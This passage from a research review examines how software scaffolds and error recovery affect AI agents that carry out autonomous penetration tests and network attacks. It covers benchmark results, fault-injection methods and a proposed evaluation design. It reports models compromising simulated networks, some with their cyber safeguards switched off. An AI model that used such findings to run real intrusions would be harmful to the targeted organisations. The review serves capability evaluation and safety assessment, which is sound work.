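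Developers may also be moving recovery into the model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a review of how people design the software around agents, describes a trend towards training planning, tool use and recovery into models through practice in interactive environments. A scaffold that supplies these abilities would then add less to a newer model, even if it worked as before.

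XBOW can no longer show much of a difference between scaffolds. When a plain agent averages 92%, a better scaffold can add at most 8 points, and probably less with models newer than GPT-5.5. A scaffold that adds nothing on XBOW could still help with a longer attack.

### Five older scaffolds on a newer model

Deng and colleagues instead kept five older scaffolds and changed the model. The table shows the share of XBOW challenges each scaffold solved, taking the best of three trials.

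| Scaffold | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT (original) | 27% | 42% |
| AutoPT | 28% | 40% |
| PentestAgent | 34% | 49% |
| Cochise | 34% | 43% |
| VulnBot | 39% | 45% |

The best scaffold solved 44% more challenges than the worst with GPT-4o and 22.5% more with GPT-5. Deng and colleagues conclude that much of the earlier work compensated for limits that newer models no longer have. For example, summaries helped with small context windows, and dividing work among agents helped models that struggled with long instructions.

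The scores converged less than those percentages suggest. The gap between best and worst shrank only from 12 to 9 percentage points, and the relative gap fell further because all the scores went up.

The results on the practice machines don't clearly support it either. Deng and colleagues report that the spread there narrowed from two machines to one, with the scaffolds solving seven or eight machines on GPT-5. That range leaves out Cochise, which solved four with each model. With Cochise included, the spread grew from two machines to four. Happe and Cito designed Cochise for Windows networks, which may justify leaving it out, but Deng and colleagues don't give a reason for doing so in this comparison.

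The ranking of the five scaffolds changed with the newer model, which is useful to know when choosing one. VulnBot was the best with GPT-4o, but PentestAgent overtook it with GPT-5. The original PentestGPT gained 15 points from the newer model, while VulnBot gained only 6.

With GPT-5, all five scaffolds also scored lower than the weakest plain agent in the Kroda tests, whose average was 50%. The two teams used different settings, so this doesn't prove that the scaffolds made GPT-5 perform worse. But that explanation would fit what Peng and colleagues saw in their logs, where badly designed tools or memory could stop a model from using abilities it already had.

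### Attacks across many machines

Deng and colleagues don't think better models will make every scaffold unnecessary. They argue that some difficulties come from the attack itself, such as planning ten or more steps ahead, deciding when to abandon a path, and keeping track of what the agent has found. XBOW's short challenges barely test these skills.

Their evidence comes mainly from GOAD, where PentestGPT v2 captured four of the five hosts and the older scaffolds captured at most two, whether the model was GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. PentestGPT v2 found a way to attack the fifth host but ran out of tokens before it could carry out the attack.

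This comparison doesn't include a strong plain agent. The raw shell captured two hosts, but it did much worse than Codex on XBOW, so Codex might have captured more than two. But the minimal coding agent that Happe and Cito tried on GOAD got no further than the first break-in. MazeRunner's lead over Claude Code on newly released practice machines also supports Deng and colleagues, although those were attacks on single machines.

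Incalmo is the strongest case for a specialised scaffold on larger networks. In tests by Singer and colleagues, small models using it beat larger models that had only a shell. Anthropic later gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a shell and standard security tools on the Equifax network. The model recognised the software on the web server within about two minutes, recalled its known flaw, and wrote a working exploit. It then used the captured server to reach the databases.

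Anthropic attributes Sonnet 4.5's two successes in five trials mainly to the model's knowledge of the flaw and skill in exploiting it, which help it avoid mistakes rather than recover from them. Its attack was still less thorough than that of the older Sonnet 3.5, which took all 48 database files with Incalmo. Anthropic credits Sonnet 4.5 with taking at least two. Without Incalmo, Sonnet 4.5 could make no meaningful progress on five of the nine networks tested.

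Models have improved a great deal since then. The UK AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The agents worked in a simple loop of reasoning and action, with standard penetration-testing tools and no defenders. Each doubling of the computation used added roughly the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off within the range tested.

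The larger of the two networks in that study is The Last Ones, a simulated company with about 20 hosts on four subnetworks. An attack takes 32 steps, and the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The other network, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system.

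In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. The AI Security Institute then reported results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. TechInformed describes a joint US and UK test of Kimi K3, whose developer later released its weights publicly.

| Model | Network | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Newer Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
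| Newer Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |

The newest result, from the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), is on Zero Energy, a harder network than The Last Ones, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so users of the public versions would not get the same results.

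Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports a result of 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Thesis9 notes that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network.

Zero Energy has no planted route, so an agent attacking it probably meets more dead ends than it would on a network designed to be solvable. The Astra models solved it every time, which suggests they are good at leaving dead ends. But the success rate doesn't measure how often they reached one, and a model that knows enough about security might avoid most of them.

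The best current models probably no longer need a layer like Incalmo's to complete an attack on a network of a few dozen machines. But the AI Security Institute compared models rather than scaffolds, so its results don't show whether such a layer would still make an attack cheaper or more thorough. The layer might also help weaker models. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones until step 11 and then stalled. The institute says it can't tell from such a result whether a model lacked the skill for the next step or couldn't sustain a long plan. High-level actions would help most with missing skills, while search rules or better record-keeping might help with planning.

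### What this means for evaluators

Someone who tests a model with only one scaffold can seriously underestimate it. GPT-5's score on XBOW ranges from 40% to 77% in these studies:

| Scaffold with GPT-5 | Score on XBOW |
|---|---|
| AutoPT, the weakest of the five older scaffolds | 40% |
| PentestAgent, the strongest of the five | 49% |
| Pi | 50% |
| OpenCode | 53% |
| Codex | 67% |
| MAPTA | 77% |

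The first two scores are the best of three trials, and those for Pi, OpenCode and Codex are averages of two passes. Differences in budgets and settings probably account for some of the range. But the three plain agents were tested under the same conditions and still differ by 17 points.

Underestimating a model's capability could affect which safeguards its developer puts in place. OpenAI classifies a model's cyber capability as Critical if, for example, the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. An evaluator who tests a model only with a poor scaffold could wrongly place it below this threshold, because the model might succeed with a better one. Astra's results in OpenAI's early tests were strong enough that the company could not rule out the Critical level.

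Short tests can hide differences between models too. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security evaluator Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol a set of individual network-attack tasks. Astra succeeded 100% of the time and Sol 94%. But on Zero Energy, Astra solved every completed run and Sol solved none. A small advantage on each step can grow into a large one over a long attack, although the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways. Irregular also found that Astra did not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

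Results also go out of date quickly. In an earlier RAND study, people with AI assistance did not do significantly better at hacking tasks than people without it. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that by April 2026 AI had made hacking abilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. The newer study tested agents rather than people using an assistant, so both the models and the way of using them had changed.

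Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that an old scaffold will help a new model as much as it helped an old one. PentestGPT v2 scored 31 points higher than a raw shell, but a plain agent with GPT-5.5 already averages 92%, so it can't gain another 31. A scaffold's advice or restrictions may even make a stronger model worse.

The safest approach is to test each new model with both a good plain agent and at least one strong specialised scaffold, on the same budget. The Kroda researchers also recommend reporting the costs of successes and failures separately. Tests of the most capable models should include long attacks on networks and more than one token budget. If a model is still making progress when its tokens run out, its score is only a lower limit on what it can do.

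## How could one tell better recovery from fewer mistakes?

To find out why a scaffold raises the success rate, researchers have to count errors and repairs in the agent's runs or introduce errors deliberately. Few have done either for penetration testing. Researchers studying coding, desktop and office agents have done more of this work, and most of their methods could be adapted to penetration testing.

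### Counting errors and repairs

The most direct measure is the recovery rate: of the errors an agent made, how many did it repair, and in how many steps?

*How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) shows why it helps to report the recovery rate separately from the error rate. In one set of runs with simulated hardware faults, the model produced a malformed tool call 11.0% of the time, and the agent recovered from 24.4% of these errors. In another set, malformed calls appeared in 61.4% of runs, but the agent recovered at almost the same rate, 25.9%. A success rate alone could have made the first agent look much better at recovering.

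The rules of a test also affect the recovery rate. In the same study, agents never recovered from "token storms", which are long outputs without a valid action, because the benchmark ended the run as soon as one occurred.

Timing is harder to measure. Zhao and colleagues, who studied coding agents on terminal tasks, had two people mark the decisive error in each of 1,184 failed runs, starting from a draft by Claude Opus 4.6. The median decisive error came at step 7, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. The median gap between that error and the point after which the agent never got back on course was one step, and 39% of the failed runs had no gap. But 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

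"Unrecoverable" here means only that this agent didn't recover. A better agent might have recovered from the same position, so the gap reflects the agent as well as the task.

Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, while failed attempts took 12. In 24% of failed runs, the agent mainly repaired the wrong problem after the point of no return, so counting repair attempts would overstate how much these agents recover.

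A model can't yet do this labelling reliably. When Zhao and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to read partial runs and flag those already past the point of no return, it caught at most 28.8% of them. People also disagree sometimes. In Yu and colleagues' audit of penetration-testing logs, Cohen's kappa was 0.70 for whether an agent had repeated a mistake within a run.

A scaffold can also change which errors remain, which is a bigger problem. Suppose an agent makes 80 easy errors and repairs 90% of them, and makes 20 hard errors and repairs 10% of them. Its overall recovery rate is 74%. A new scaffold then prevents 70 of the easy errors. The agent still repairs each kind at the same rate, but its overall recovery rate falls to 37% because 20 of the 30 remaining errors are hard. A scaffold that is good at preventing mistakes could therefore appear to make recovery worse.

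### Breaking the same thing for every scaffold

Fault injection makes recovery comparable across agents by giving each one the same error. The researcher makes a tool fail, or alters its output, and watches what the agent does next. In the model from the first section, the agent that made half as many errors and the agent that repaired a larger share of its errors each finished 46% of attacks. If the researcher forces an error at one of the ten steps, the agent that makes fewer errors finishes about 25% of attacks and the agent that is better at repair finishes about 37%.

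An agent that fails after a fault may have been unable to do the task anyway. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, therefore ran each office task twice, once normally and once with a fault. They calculated

conditional recovery = tasks completed both with and without the fault / tasks completed without it

Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of normal runs, but their conditional recovery was only 46.7% when an action succeeded and its confirmation never arrived. Agents that just tried again carried out the action twice in 53% of trials, so a retry can create a new problem.

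*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents on a real installation of GitLab, a program for managing code projects. The agents had to read files, create an issue and write a report. Gupta supplied the exact text, so the test measured whether they could carry out the steps. The agents faced faults including temporary refusals, false confirmation that a check had passed, and permission withdrawn halfway through. Software examined the actual files and issues, and separately checked whether the agent had followed the required procedure.

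One comparison separates scripted fallback from recovery by the model. With GPT-4o mini and temporary refusals, the basic setup succeeded in 21 of 48 runs. Adding one automatic retry raised this to 46, and so did giving the model another turn instead, although code made the repair when the retry was automatic. With a false confirmation, the automatic retry hardly helped (3 of 24 runs succeeded), while another turn led to 23 successes. The files were correct in all these runs, so the improvement came from the agent completing the required checks.

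Gupta's main experiment, with 1,944 planned runs, compared advice on how to recover with a neutral reminder to take another turn. The advice lowered GPT-4o mini's success rate by 8.3 percentage points. The results for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 were inconclusive. In all 20 cases where GPT-4o mini succeeded with the reminder but failed with the advice, it made no further tool calls after receiving the advice in response to a temporary refusal. The advice included the instruction "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete", which may explain why it stopped.

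A revised version of the advice helped GPT-4o mini in later tests. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 completed every recoverable case with a known outcome, so these faults are too easy to show differences between scaffolds on current models.

The faults that agents find harder to handle often produce no error message. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agents on 120 faulty tool responses, 40 of which contained bad data, such as outdated figures, without an error message. DeepSeek, the best of the five, handled 29 of those 40 and 76 of the other 80. Llama handled 13 of the 40 and 64 of the 80. A test that only makes tools crash would miss much of this weakness.

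But an agent can't notice a silent fault until it sees contrary evidence. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found 44 runs in which an agent relied on false information and saw contrary evidence at some point. In 27 of them, the agent saw the evidence only after first using the information. Only the other 17 show an agent using false information despite evidence against it.

The same fault may not reach every scaffold. If a researcher breaks one scanning tool, a plain agent may use another, while an agent working through a high-level layer may call neither. Causing the fault in the target or the network connection is fairer, because all the tools depend on them. The researcher must also set how long the fault lasts, because retrying helps only if the failure is temporary.

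### Handing over a failed run

Tool faults mostly imitate execution errors. To test recovery from bad decisions, a researcher can stop a failed run partway and let another agent continue.

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures recovery separately from mistake avoidance, using a benchmark named OS-RecoveryEval. The researchers collected 619 failed runs by six models on long desktop tasks. People identified the root error in each run, meaning the earliest action that the agent never undid and that spoiled a task it could still have completed. The researchers repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes, then replayed each run to as many as six points, from 0 to 25 steps after the root error, which gave 2,250 starting positions.

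Each model took over its own failures, once for each of three levels of help:

| What the agent learned | Recovered, all six models | Recovered, three strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5% | 18.0% |
| That an error had occurred | 6.4% | 24.3% |
| Where the error was | 10.0% | 36.8% |

The hints split recovery into noticing an error, finding it and repairing it. The hint about the error's location made the largest difference, but the strongest models still failed in 63% of cases when they had it. In tasks that spanned several programs, 93% of agents given this hint returned to the program where the error began, up from 33%, but only 9% then completed the task.

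A different team from the one that marked decisive errors found a similar gap in software work (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Debugging the Debuggers*). Their system correctly diagnosed 65% of 257 failures, but a second attempt with its guidance succeeded in only 22%.

Recovery also depends on how soon the model takes over after an error. Without hints, GPT 5.5 recovered from 26% of its errors when it took over immediately, and Claude Opus 4.8 from 29%. After a delay of 25 steps, none of the six models recovered from any. By then the screenshot of the error had dropped out of the context, which held only the latest 20 screenshots.

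These figures aren't a fair ranking of the models, because each model had to recover from its own mistakes. GPT 5.5 completed more tasks from a clean start than Opus 4.8 (85% against 69%), but its overall recovery rate was slightly lower. Hu and colleagues point out that the few tasks GPT 5.5 failed were harder.

One can measure recovery separately by starting two agents from the same failed states. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on examples of repair recovered from 14.9% of the states in which Kimi-K3 had failed, compared with 12.0% for Kimi-K3, though it did far worse from a clean start (24.5% against 66.9%). The difference in recovery is only five states out of 175, with one try at each, so it could be chance. But even roughly equal recovery suggests that completing tasks and repairing failed attempts are partly separate abilities.

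The agent's memory is the difficult part of comparing scaffolds, because each scaffold stores it differently. A plain agent can start from a transcript, but Cochise needs a task tree and Incalmo needs a database. Someone has to convert the failed run into each format, and tidying up the notes in the process may do much of the agent's recovery for it. The converted records should therefore contain the same facts and the same wrong beliefs.

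### Supplying the correct result of one stage

Another method removes an error instead of adding one. In *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the log audit, tested agents on 70 web targets. If an agent failed to identify the vulnerability, the researchers told it what the vulnerability was and let it attempt the exploit. In some runs, agents also had access to verified exploit templates.

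Without templates, Hexstrike-AI, an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, identified 38 of the 70 vulnerabilities but exploited 43 when given the right answer wherever it had failed. With templates, it exploited 57. In 51 cases across the tests without templates, an agent failed at reconnaissance but then exploited the target, an ability that an ordinary end-to-end test would not have shown.

This method separates the stages but doesn't isolate recovery. When the agent identifies the wrong vulnerability, the researchers correct it, so it doesn't have to notice the mistake itself. The templates probably prevent many errors in the exploit, though an agent could also consult a template after a failure. Yu and colleagues credit Hexstrike-AI with strong error recovery, but they don't report how many errors it made or how many it repaired.

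Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *PentestEval*, corrected several stages in turn. They used a fixed sequence of steps with GPT-4o on 12 web scenarios, three times each:

| Correct results supplied | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| List of possible weaknesses | 50% |
| Also which of them apply to the target | 53% |
| Also which one to attack next | 67% |

The table gives an estimate of how much a scaffold of this kind could gain by preventing all errors in the early stages. However, the credit each stage gets depends on the order in which the stages are made error-free, since a perfect choice of attack would be worth less without a good list to choose from.

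Yang and colleagues also tested repair directly, on 36 exploits with syntax errors. Models fixed about 60% of them in up to five tries, but an exploit counted as fixed if it merely ran. Among newly written exploits, 69% ran and only 26% had the intended effect, so the repair rate is a poor measure of how often the agent would be able to resume the attack.

Starting a test partway through an attack limits what it can show. Peng and colleagues note that the prepared starting state is idealised and that isolating a stage cuts off information from earlier ones. A test that gives the agent a correct list of weaknesses can't show whether the agent would have gone back to look for a missing one.

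### Swapping the planner or the executor

A researcher can find which part of a scaffold repairs errors by keeping the planner and replacing the executor, then doing the reverse. Singer and colleagues ran the first of these tests when they replaced Incalmo's code with models, but they didn't report repairs separately.

A complete test would run two planners and two executors in all four combinations, with the same injected faults. Local repair has improved if a new executor fixes more faults before they reach the planner, and plan-level recovery has improved if a new planner more often finds another route after the executor gives up. Success rates can't distinguish these improvements, so the test would also need to record whether the planner or the executor made each repair.

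The result can still mislead because the planner and executor depend on each other. A better executor may write clearer failure reports, so the same planner makes better decisions and seems to have improved. Or a planner may do badly with an unfamiliar executor only because it specifies tasks in the wrong form.

The closest existing experiment, *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026), compared whole scaffolds by running three agent frameworks with two sizes of the same open-weight model. Faults reduced the average score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The 120-billion-parameter model kept no larger a share of its normal score than the 20-billion-parameter model, but some frameworks handled faults better than others. This suggests that error handling in the surrounding code can matter more than model size, at least for these two models and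 mostly permanent faults.

### What changes when the target can break

Failed attacks can lock accounts or crash services, which makes it harder to give every scaffold the same test. A scaffold that inherits a locked account faces a different problem from one that doesn't.

Hu and colleagues replayed a recorded run, with automatic updates and notifications switched off so that the same actions would produce the same state. Replay is risky in penetration testing because an exploit may work only some of the time and logins can expire between runs. Saving a snapshot of every machine, including the attacker's, would be safer, but researchers would have to check that open connections still work after restoring the snapshots.

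They should also check that each failed state is still recoverable. One way is to run a tested script, written with knowledge of the network, that tries to reach the goal from that state. If the script fails, they should count the state separately as irreversible damage, because no scaffold could have recovered from it. Avoiding such damage is valuable, but it counts as preventing mistakes rather than recovering from them.

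Finally, the test needs evidence from the target, not just the agent's own report of success. It also needs a record of the stages the agent completed, so that a run that recovers from an error and later fails at something else still counts as a recovery.

### An experiment with three scaffolds

A feasible test would run the same current model in a plain coding agent, a high-level action layer like Incalmo, and a search-based scaffold like PentestGPT v2. It would need ten emulated networks, each with about a dozen machines and at least two routes to the goal. All three scaffolds would have the same exploits, either as ready-made tools or inside the action layer. Otherwise the test would partly compare their exploit libraries.

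Every run would start from a snapshot in which the attacker already controls one machine, with the same findings in each scaffold's own format. There would be five versions of each snapshot:

- no added error
- a connection that fails once and then works
- a permanently closed route, with another still open
- a scan that silently omits one service, which a second scan would show
- a failed run in which the previous agent spent ten steps on a dead end

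With five repeats, this comes to 750 runs. All scaffolds would have the same limits on tokens, time and actions against the target. The action limit matters because a high-level layer can send many commands without using any tokens.

The researchers would count the errors that occur naturally in runs with no added errors, and compare success with and without each added error. They would also log whether code or the model made each repair, and after how many steps.

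| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| A scaffold makes fewer errors and wins the clean runs, but loses as large a share of its success to added errors as the plain agent | It mainly prevents mistakes |
| The search-based scaffold matches the plain agent in clean runs but does better after closed routes and dead ends | It improves recovery from planning errors |
| The action layer does better only after the brief connection failure, and the logs show code retrying | It benefits from scripted fallback |
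| The search-based scaffold handles closed routes better but brief failures worse | It leaves paths too early |
| The silent omission hurts all three equally | None of them helps the model question its information |
| The plain agent matches both scaffolds throughout | The model no longer needs them on networks like these |
| All three succeed almost every time | The networks or errors are too easy |

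Each scaffold would have 50 runs per type of error. If success rates are near 50%, two scaffolds would have to differ by about 20 percentage points for the difference to be clearly distinguishable from chance. Pooling all four types of error would lower that threshold to about 10 points, or somewhat more because runs on the same network resemble each other. But pooling would also hide the differences between types of error that most of the table depends on, so adding networks would be better than adding types of error.
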